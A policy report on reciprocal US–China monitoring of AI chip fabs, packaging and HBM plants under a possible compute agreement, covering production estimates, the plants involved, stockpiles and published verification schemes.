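# Reciprocal monitoring of chip foundries and packaging plants under a US–China compute agreement

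## How AI chips are made and what each government can already see

Reciprocal monitoring of chip plants is a proposed arrangement between the United States and China. Each government would declare how many AI chips its plants make and let the other check that number, using inspectors at the plant or instruments that count what passes through. This is meant to support a wider agreement that limits or counts computing power ("compute"), which largely determines how big an AI model a country can train and how many copies of it can run at once. The plants are foundries, or fabs, which make chips on silicon wafers, and packaging plants, which join processors and memory into one working device.

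No US–China compute agreement exists as of December 2026, and the two sides would enter negotiations with unequal chip production and unequal knowledge of each other's output. The United States and its partners, above all Taiwan and South Korea, make far more AI chips than China does, and the companies that sell them tell investors a good deal about quantities. China's chips are weaker, and outsiders have to estimate its output from leaks, dismantled hardware and customs records. In this report, "baseline knowledge" means what each side knows about the other before any agreement.

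### Where the talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI twice this autumn, but not chip production. At a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported these agreements but no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

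The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue about sharing testing methods and alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened those controls with a rule that restricts Chinese developers' rental of US chips in overseas data centers and Chinese designers' access to foreign foundries (Rhodium Group,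 *Recursive Self-Denial*). Neither meeting produced a limit on compute or a count of it. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### From design to server

An AI chip begins as a layout drawn by a design company. Nvidia and Google design chips and pay a foundry, mostly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Huawei, China's leading designer, now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. A foundry turns the layout into a set of masks and uses light to print the circuit onto a wafer, layer by layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which the foundry or a packaging firm cuts apart.

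Yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that yield falls exponentially with die area. In the simplest model, $Y = e^{-AD}$, where *A* is the area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimeter (an illustrative figure, since SMIC publishes none). A die of 665 square millimeters, the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, then yields about 26%. A die of 400 square millimeters, the size in the newer Ascend 950, yields about 45%. Epoch thinks the higher yield is probably why Huawei moved to the smaller die.

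Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce in separate plants by stacking dies of ordinary DRAM, the working memory found in any computer. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks. Technicians test the finished packages, and assembly firms mount the good ones on boards and build the boards into servers. Epoch assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, so the chips that leave a packaging plant in June come from wafers that a fab started around January.

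### Where an AI chip becomes recognizable

A chip's layout shows exactly what the chip will do, but it is also the designer's most valuable secret. AI chips are much harder to identify on the fab floor. Processors for phones and processors for AI can run through the same machines on the same process, and an observer can't tell from a closed box of wafers which kind it holds. Looking at the wafers themselves helps, because AI dies are usually several times larger than phone dies and have a different pattern. But size alone is unreliable, because a designer can split a processor into smaller dies and rejoin them in the package.

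Counting HBM stacks is a good way to track Nvidia's AI chips, but it would miss many of Huawei's. Few products outside AI and high-performance computing use finished HBM stacks, whereas a DRAM wafer could end up in a laptop. But Huawei is so short of HBM that it designed one version of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, around slower memory. Epoch estimates that this version makes up half of Huawei's 2026 units.

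Packaging gives the chip its final form by joining its processor dies and memory into one object that a person can count, and testing then measures its speed. After that, the chip is harder to follow, at least on paper, because the customs codes for processors and computer assemblies cover both AI accelerators and ordinary chips, according to World Trade Atlas, a trade statistics site. Inspectors could therefore recognize AI chips most easily between the packaging line and the loading dock of the server factory. Before packaging, they would have to examine the dies or trust what the plant told them.

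### What China can learn about production on the US side

Chinese analysts can read everything that Western analysts read, and there is a lot of it.

- Company accounts are the main source. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip numbers from its reported revenue and estimated average prices, and works out Google's purchases from the earnings commentary of its supplier Broadcom. Amazon disclosed volumes for one of its chips outright.
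- Executives talk about demand. Nvidia reported a $500 billion order backlog for 2025 and 2026, and its chief executive later predicted sales of at least $1 trillion through 2027, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) recounts.
- Outside estimates now follow within weeks of a quarter's end. In early November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Broadcom's shipments of Google chips for the third quarter at roughly 800,000.
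- Component use is also open to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public tool that tracks how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity each leading designer consumes.
- The buyers are few and large. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by the count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- China sells to the industry. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originates there, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Order volumes could give Beijing a rough sign of how busy the plants are, although this is an inference and Ruberry does not draw it.

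### What the United States can learn about Chinese production

Huawei does not break out its chip sales in this way, and the sources on the Chinese side are more scattered.

- Huawei announces its plans. At an engineering conference in 2026 it presented a chip roadmap, from which Epoch takes the expected performance of each generation.
- Insiders leak. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, reprinted a Bloomberg story in which unnamed people described Huawei's internal production projections, including its yield estimates and its stock of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* passes on a reported target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026.
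- Engineers take chips apart. One teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so part of "Chinese" output had in fact come from foreign plants.
- Customs records sometimes disagree in useful ways. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads as a sign of smuggling.
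- Indictments, press investigations and government records document individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of such records and thinks its total almost certainly too low.
- Toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands still sell chipmaking equipment to China. Their sales records should put a ceiling on what Chinese fabs can process, though a loose one.

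Most of these sources show what Huawei plans, what it bought or what somebody smuggled, and none counts the output of a Chinese production line. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the country's infrastructure is opaque, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters. American intelligence agencies may know more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt at a public count, expresses hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

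### Current estimates

Analysts convert the computing capacity of different chips into a common unit. A B300-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia B300, a leading chip of the current generation, and an H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip. By Epoch's performance figures, one B300 has about 3.4 times the capacity of an H100.

The Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce roughly 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith (2026) cited these figures in June in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee. "United States" must mean chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Epoch's September estimate is newer and covers only Nvidia on the American side.

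| Estimate for 2026 | US side | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, cited by Feith | 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia only: 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |
| The same, converted at 3.4 to 1 | about 6.8 million B300-equivalents | about 260,000 B300-equivalents |

The conversion is rough, and the Institute may weigh chips differently, but Epoch's central figure for Huawei is well above the top of the Institute's range and about four times the bottom. The US figures differ too, and by more than the table suggests, because Google's chips would come on top of Epoch's number for Nvidia (about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone). But the US gap is perhaps a third, and much of it could come from when each group made its estimate and whose chips it included.

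Epoch's method for Huawei shows why the Chinese figure is so uncertain. Epoch starts from memory, the scarcest input, and estimates how many chips each source of memory could support. That gives 750,000 chips with the slower memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more with newly smuggled HBM. The sum, 1.5 million, matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the two figures may not be independent, because half of Epoch's total is the reported target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which comes from a leaked plan. Epoch is much more confident in the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's than in the count, and says that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

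Estimates for China have also changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), tested its argument against a "very aggressive" assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 is also 800,000. CFR's conclusion that Huawei lags far behind still easily holds, but a baseline that doubles on review would be a bigger problem for a treaty that allowed each side a fixed number of chips.

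An observer who knew SMIC's exact capacity could still be wrong about Huawei's output of AI chips many times over, because Huawei needs only a small share of that capacity to make them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to reach 100,000 through a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point nearer 20,000. About 140 dies of 400 square millimeters fit on a standard wafer. If half of them work, the million or so Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate, with two dies each, would take about 2,500 wafers a month.

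China can also use more compute than its own chip production provides, because Chinese firms import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. The newest claim is at the high end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) says SemiAnalysis data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Rhodium Group's scenarios, which include all channels, start from a US lead of about six or seven to one in 2027, compared with roughly 25 to one when Epoch compares Nvidia's output with Huawei's.

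### Why counting data centers is not enough

Large data centers are visible from space, but counting them can't replace monitoring the factories, because outsiders have not located most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, start from Epoch's tally of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and the remainder to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. The data centers it had located held just 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch was looking only for very large sites, so a determined search would find more, but satellites can miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, and expect detection to fail somewhere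 below that.

A production figure turns the search into bookkeeping:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − chips in declared data centers

Without an estimate of chip production, a survey of data centers gives only a minimum, and any error in that estimate carries over directly into the result. The Institute for Progress's estimates of Huawei's output for the year span 98,000 B300-equivalents, or about 330,000 H100-equivalents. That much compute could fill more than thirty sites at the limit of what satellites can detect, though Huawei's chips probably draw more power for the same work, which would make the sites somewhat easier to spot. China can estimate American output well in percentage terms, but an error of just 2.3% would equal the Institute's highest estimate of Huawei's entire output that year.

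A second advantage of counting chips at the plants, which Koopmanschap and Barten stress, is that the governments would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of the agreement. If every new chip is recorded as it leaves the factory, none can slip into hidden sites afterwards. The initial search would still be necessary because neither government could work out from today's factory output where the chips of earlier years went. The factories are much easier to find than the data centers. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processor dies and dominates advanced packaging, while three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM outside China.

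## The plants an agreement would have to cover

A few companies dominate AI chip production, but together they own dozens of plants, and an inspection agreement has to name individual plants. The table below lists the main sites in late 2026 and the government whose permission inspectors would need for each. Inspectors would also need the owners' cooperation.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometers. A smaller number means denser circuits, though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Nvidia's current chips come from TSMC's 4-nanometer process, part of its 5-nanometer family, and Huawei's come from 7-nanometer-class lines at SMIC.

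The capacity figures come from different kinds of sources, and most describe a whole company or country. Epoch AI estimates from revenue, as it does for Nvidia, that TSMC produced about 325,000 processor wafers a month at 3 and 5 nanometers in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch's range for the end of 2026 comes from trade reports, and techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a higher range from the research firm TrendForce.

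*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the share of the largest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) maker, SK Hynix, at about 57% of the market. It puts the market's concentration index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, at 4,174. SK Hynix accounts for 3,249 of that (57²), leaving 925 for the other two firms. Those two firms split the remaining 43% of the market, and their squared shares add up to 925 only if each holds just over a fifth.

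Estimates for Chinese fabs vary widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's total below 20,000 advanced wafers a month in February, well under SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC alone. The bank UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 for all nodes at 28 nanometers and below, according to Tom's Hardware, which favors the lower figure.

| Owner | Place | Role | Approximate capacity | Consent needed from |
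|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US-aligned** | | | | |
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung | Processor dies | 325,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm, end of 2025, including Arizona | Taiwan |
| TSMC | Zhunan, Chiayi, Tainan | Advanced packaging | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month (Epoch AI) or 120,000–140,000 (techsoda), end of 2026 | Taiwan |
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | Processor dies, one fab running | Over 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, plus other customers | United States |
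| Samsung | Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek | Processor dies, HBM | Just over a fifth of HBM | South Korea |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | Processor dies | – | United States |
| Intel | Oregon, Arizona, New Mexico; Ireland | Mostly its own processors; advanced packaging | – | United States, Ireland |
| SK Hynix | Icheon, Cheongju | HBM | 57% of HBM | South Korea |
| Micron | Hiroshima; Taichung; Idaho | HBM and other memory | Just over a fifth of HBM | Japan, Taiwan, United States |
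| ASE | Kaohsiung, Taichung | Packaging and testing | – | Taiwan |
| Amkor | Incheon; Arizona (not yet open) | Packaging and testing | – | South Korea, United States |
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| SMIC | SMIC South, Shanghai | Largest 7 nm line in China | Under 20,000 wafers a month for all of China (Reuters); 60,000 for all of SMIC (SemiAnalysis) | China |
| SMIC | Newer fabs in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin | Officially 28 nm | Advanced share unknown | China |
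| Fabs with reported links to Huawei | Guangdong province, Wuhan | Processor dies, some pilot lines | – | China |
| Hua Hong and its affiliate Huali | Shanghai, Chengdu | Older chips; developing 7 nm | – | China |
| CXMT | Hefei, Beijing, Shanghai | DRAM, early HBM | 250,000–300,000 DRAM wafers a month; 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | China |
| JCET, Tongfu | Jiangsu province | Packaging, HBM stacking | – | China |
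| **Foreign-owned, in China** | | | | |
| SK Hynix | Wuxi, Dalian | DRAM, flash storage | – | China |
| Samsung | Xi'an | Flash storage | – | China |
| TSMC | Nanjing | Older processors | – | China |

A dash means no usable estimate of AI-related output was available. The three Taiwanese towns listed for TSMC's packaging come from a market note, *Has HBM replaced CoWoS as the binding constraint on AI accelerator output?* (2026). CoWoS is TSMC's name for its main advanced packaging method.

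### Most of the US side is outside the United States

Even if Washington opened every chip plant on American soil, Chinese inspectors would see only a small part of the relevant production. TSMC has one working fab in Arizona. It has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Its customers include both Nvidia and Apple, and many of the chips inspectors counted there would go into phones and watches.

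TSMC ships the AI dies it makes in Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging, the website Live in the Future notes, because it only started early construction on an Arizona packaging plant this year. In Taiwan the dies are combined with memory stacks that come mostly from South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92% and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. The first figure comes from a 2021 study that predates the Arizona fab, but one fab will not have changed it much.

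A treaty between the United States and China could not bind South Korea or Japan, and Taiwan's disputed status makes its consent even harder to get. The United States does have leverage, because American law claims control over foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American part, although it exempts 33 allied countries (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee). Such pressure might persuade an ally to sign, but the agreement would still need that ally's consent. China largely avoids this problem because nearly every plant on the Chinese list is on territory it governs.

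An agreement would have to cover the foreign-owned plants in China, even though they make no leading AI chips. The strongest reason is the SK Hynix plant in Wuxi, which makes DRAM. Chinese packaging firms are learning to stack DRAM into HBM. TSMC's Nanjing fab can make 16-nanometer processors, which fall just inside the American definition of an advanced chip.

Beijing could let inspectors into the Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China, but the trade secrets inside belong to the companies, which would probably want their own governments involved in the negotiations. Washington also has some influence over whether the plants stay up to date. In September 2025 it withdrew the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix brought American tools into their Chinese plants, effective at the end of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and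 China* (2025). If each side counted only its own companies' plants, those owned by companies from other countries would be on neither list. Assigning every plant to the state where it is located avoids that.

### Are there really only a few plants?

Supporters of monitoring often argue that it is feasible because so few plants make AI chips. One draft treaty appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that calls for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. According to the treaty's notes, most AI chips are made with TSMC's 5-nanometer process family, which probably only two or three plants run. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise count only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities and HBM makers worldwide, and conclude that halting production would be feasible if tracking failed.

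This claim holds up well for world output. TSMC and the three big memory makers account for at least 90% of the supply at each step, and a few of their sites produce most of it. But China's production is such a small part of the world market that these shares are almost no guide to it. Inspectors who covered every 5-nanometer plant would miss all the Ascend dies that SMIC makes for Huawei.

An agreement would have to cover many Chinese plants relative to their output. McGuire names SMIC South as China's most advanced fab, then gives examples of chipmakers missing from the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist: three newer SMIC sites, three fabs with ties to Huawei, CXMT's plants in three cities and Huali's in two. Two blacklisted neighbors of the Huawei-linked fabs bring the total to fourteen, not counting packaging plants. The US government has separately blacklisted sixteen Chinese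 fabs that it believes do advanced work, and the two lists partly overlap. Twenty or thirty sites therefore seems a realistic guess for China, though its leading chip designer has perhaps a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output.

That is still a manageable number of places to visit. Confirming that the list is right is harder, because the ownership or purpose of several plants is disputed. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that three new fabs would serve Huawei and could together outproduce SMIC's comparable lines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), which summarizes the story, adds that their ownership was uncertain and that Huawei denied planning a fab of its own. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and runs them through a growing network of shell companies.

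SMIC's newer fabs are officially for making 28-nanometer chips, but McGuire says evidence points to work well below 28 nanometers. He was arguing for tighter export controls and did not present the evidence, so his claim is a reason to inspect the plants but does not yet establish what they make.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a fab for frontier AI chips could not be built in secret today because it would be too big and complex. They are probably right, but a government that wanted undeclared chips could use a known fab and describe it as something else.

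An agreement could list fabs by their equipment. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest tracking extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This would identify no fabs in China, because the Dutch government has blocked EUV exports there since 2019. SMIC makes its 7-nanometer chips with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. By McGuire's count, China bought 90 of these machines in 2024, or 70% of ASML's sales of the type that year, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

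A rule that covered every fab with such a machine would leave much less room for false descriptions, but it would also make the list much longer. Ordinary 28-nanometer fabs use the same machines, and by McGuire's figures, almost 60% of the fabs that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 to make chips of that generation or older are in China. A compromise would be to declare all of these fabs and inspect them only occasionally, with permanent monitoring at the plants that admit to advanced work.

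### Fabs, packaging plants or the whole chain

An agreement limited to logic fabs would cover the plants that are hardest to build or hide, and it would apply to AI chips regardless of the memory they use. But inspectors would also have to monitor many wafers that have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's 3-to-5-nanometer wafers in 2025. The rest went to other chips, such as those in phones and laptops.

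The agreement would need a cutoff, and it would not cover chips made on older processes. A cutoff at 7 nanometers would include Huawei's current Ascend chips. But the Congressional Research Service describes a workaround in which a designer combines several older dies in one package, and TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether Huawei might use packaging similarly to make up for its dated process. Groq, an American firm, made its first AI chip on a 14-nanometer process without HBM. American export rules draw the line at 14 to 16 nanometers, which would also be safer for the agreement than 7. Chips made on still older processes need more silicon and power for the same work, so cheating with them would bring a smaller gain, though still some.

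Fab inspectors would also miss dies made before the agreement or bought abroad. They could count the dies leaving the fab but not the chips made from them.

AI chips make up a much larger share of the work at packaging plants than at fabs. The same four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, so an inspector on one of TSMC's CoWoS lines would see little besides AI chips. Inspectors at packaging plants would also catch some things that fab inspectors miss. They could count an old die or a memory stack from a warehouse once it reached a declared line, and they would see chips assembled from 14-nanometer dies as well as 4-nanometer ones, since both go through the same packaging step.

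Some AI chips don't need advanced packaging. In 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia said it would develop a chip for China with GDDR7 instead of HBM. GDDR7 is graphics memory that sits on the circuit board beside the processor, so a single-die chip that uses it needs only ordinary packaging. An agreement that covered only advanced packaging would miss such a chip, as well as Groq's. Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses slower memory, but a plant still has to join its two dies. Inspectors would therefore catch it only if the agreement defined advanced packaging to include any joining of processor dies, not just the attachment of HBM.

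The other gap is undeclared packaging lines. It is small on the US side because TSMC dominates packaging, but several Chinese firms are developing packaging skills at once, and SemiAnalysis warns that in China one company can always hand a critical step to another. If inspectors could cover only one stage, packaging would be the best choice on the US side, while fabs would probably be better in China, where 7-nanometer lines are scarcer than packaging lines. A reciprocal agreement can hardly inspect different stages on each side, which is a good argument for inspecting both fabs and packaging plants on both sides.

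Covering memory plants would give inspectors a third number to compare. Suppose CXMT declared 2 million HBM stacks in a year, the amount SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, and Chinese packaging plants declared 400,000 chips with eight stacks each. Those chips would contain 3.2 million stacks, so 1.2 million must have come from a stockpile, a smuggler or an undeclared plant.

Monitoring stacked DRAM would require access to memory makers, most of whose output has nothing to do with AI. CXMT alone processes at least 250,000 DRAM wafers a month. Inspectors could avoid monitoring most of that production by starting at the step where a plant stacks the DRAM. The big foreign memory makers do this in-house. In China, JCET and Tongfu are building the capacity to do it for CXMT, which is a second reason to cover their plants.

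The more ambitious proposals recommend covering the whole chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start monitoring at fabrication and halt AI chip production at any plant where monitoring proved impossible. Even this scope would miss some less capable chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but a state could use large numbers of either for AI, though less efficiently. An older-process chip with ordinary memory and packaging, made at a fab the agreement did not list, would also escape monitoring.

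### Dies and memory from before the agreement

Monitors can count only what a plant makes after they arrive. Those at fabs and memory plants would miss dies and memory already in warehouses, and China has held very large stocks of both. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made in breach of US export controls, and China bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

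It is unclear how much of the stock remains. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year and the TSMC dies by the middle of 2026. Epoch's newer estimate shows Huawei still using foreign HBM in 2026, so either the stock lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected or smugglers added to it.

The dies may also have lasted longer because memory limited production. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. It calculates in one place that the available dies would have been enough for 1.175 million, and in another it puts SMIC's production at enough for nearly 1.5 million. The leftover dies would be enough for between 370,000 and 700,000 chips, most of them unfinished for lack of memory. If Huawei received a large shipment of HBM after an agreement began, it could sharply increase its chip output while every monitored fab reported normal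 production.

One modest warehouse could hold such a stock. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, and twice as many if half failed. Fabs carry wafers in boxes of 25, so the stock would fill roughly 1,500 to 3,000 boxes.

The US side also has stocks. Epoch's methodology notes list $21.4 billion of inventory on Nvidia's books in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of unfinished work and $8.8 billion of finished products. They also cite a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. An H200 has the same raw computing capacity as an H100, so this stock was equal to about four fifths of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output, and China would want it included in the opening count.

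Negotiations would give both governments time to stockpile more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states which expect a ban on advanced AI may stockpile compute in advance, and this has already happened on a small scale with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On December 2, 2024, Washington announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due on December 31. Between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, enough for about 875,000 chips with eight stacks each. Talks on a compute agreement would probably give more than a month's notice.

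The obvious remedy is an audit of stocks on the agreement's first day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits in its entry on fab inspections. The auditors would need access to warehouses, distributors and testing firms as well as the plants, and they could check only the stocks they were shown. Inspectors at packaging plants could catch dies hidden from the audit, since a die is useless until somebody packages it. This is perhaps the strongest reason to cover packaging plants as well as fabs.

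### How the list is changing

The Chinese list is gaining new owners as well as new plants. As recently as August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) described SMIC as the country's only 7-nanometer-class foundry. Fifteen Chinese AI chip designers were competing for its limited capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Inspectors who looked only for Huawei's designs would therefore already miss some Chinese AI chips.

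Hua Hong and several chipmakers with links to Huawei want to make chips at 7 nanometers or below, as SMIC does. Reuters reports a plan to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and Tom's Hardware reports a further goal of half a million by 2030. Export controls may well frustrate these ambitions, but an agreement that fixed its list of plants at signing would be out of date within a year or two. The agreement would need to require each side to declare new fabs during construction, when the building is easy to see and the machines are still arriving.

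American policy is adding plants to the other list. TSMC's second Arizona fab was due to start receiving equipment this quarter, and the third should follow in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC aims for volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027 and at the third by the end of the decade. It was preparing the site for a fourth by July and broke ground on a fifth on December 4. The full plan includes from six to more than ten logic fabs, plus packaging plants, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

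Washington could open each of these plants to monitoring on its own authority. None of them replaces a plant in Taiwan, whose government says it does not intend to relocate the industry. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below should be in the United States by the early 2030s, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. Monitoring the other 70% would still need Taipei's consent. So would monitoring most of the packaging for now, since TSMC has not said when its Arizona packaging plant will open or which chips it will handle.

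## Published schemes for monitoring chip plants

Researchers wrote the published schemes for monitoring these plants. Governments have dealt only with smaller matters, such as the channel for AI incidents. The researchers mostly want to stop states from developing dangerous AI in secret, and chip plants are only part of that problem. Some schemes cover the plants in an appendix or a treaty article, others in a few paragraphs or one entry in a table.

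### Ways to cheat and ways to catch it

The earliest of these schemes appears in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study of how states have verified nuclear treaties. Baker imagines a treaty that requires each state to report its cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organization. Every chip would have a unique identifier. States could keep data-center chips only at production plants, data centers, storage sites and sites that destroy old chips, except during brief transit between them.

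A state that wants a secret stock of chips must either make them secretly or move declared chips to an undeclared location. Baker considers six ways to do this and gives methods for detecting each.

| Way to cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Under-report the output of a declared fab | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on purchases of materials; portal monitoring |
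| Hide extra machines in a declared fab | Searches for undeclared machines; comparison of the building with its declared layout; checks on purchases of machines and materials; portal monitoring |
| Build an undeclared fab | Satellites and other national intelligence; suppliers' sales records; challenge inspections |
| Divert chips from a data center or storage site | Spot checks on randomly chosen identifiers; video cameras |
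| Divert chips in transit | Video cameras throughout the journey; spot checks at data centers and storage sites |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site, or a storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete |

Most of these methods come from nuclear treaties. Portal monitoring means continuously inspecting everything that leaves a plant through its gates. Baker would also inspect what enters, because a hidden machine must be brought into the plant before it can make anything. A challenge inspection is a visit to a particular site to resolve a suspicion about it.

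The scheme relies on overlapping methods. A state would have to evade at least two of them to obtain a secret stock of chips and at least two more to keep and use it, and an insider might still reveal the violation. Baker counts at least five layers of defense and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. The evidence for this is the record of similar methods in nuclear treaties rather than a trial at a fab. Baker wrote the appendix to show that familiar methods could work, and stresses that it is not a policy suggestion.

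The scheme would have trouble detecting a foundry that declares its total output honestly but labels some of its AI wafers as phone wafers. The foundry's purchases of materials and an instrument's count of wafers would both match the declaration. This would be a serious gap at fabs that make mostly non-AI wafers. To catch the mislabeling, inspectors would have to examine the wafers or follow them to the packaging plant, but Baker's list of sites doesn't include packaging plants.

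Baker also estimates that interrupting data centers for inspections would cost about 0.006% of world output a year, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker treats the cost at fabs as small, but this holds only if inspectors can verify output without stopping production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. Otherwise, Baker warns, costs could be much higher.

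### Inspecting the fab itself

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among its ten methods. It suggests that inspectors could work out the most chips a plant could make by measuring its floor area and counting its lithography machines, which print the circuits. They could also sample chips midway through production to confirm that the chips have any monitoring features the agreement requires. If occasional visits were not enough, inspectors could monitor the plant continuously.

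A ceiling on AI chip output based on a plant's machines would help at a plant that makes little besides AI chips. At SMIC it would be many times too high, because Huawei's AI chips need only a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity. Wasil and colleagues also expect inspectors to use a plant's EUV machines to determine what kinds of chips it can make. That test would not work in China, because its fabs have no EUV machines.

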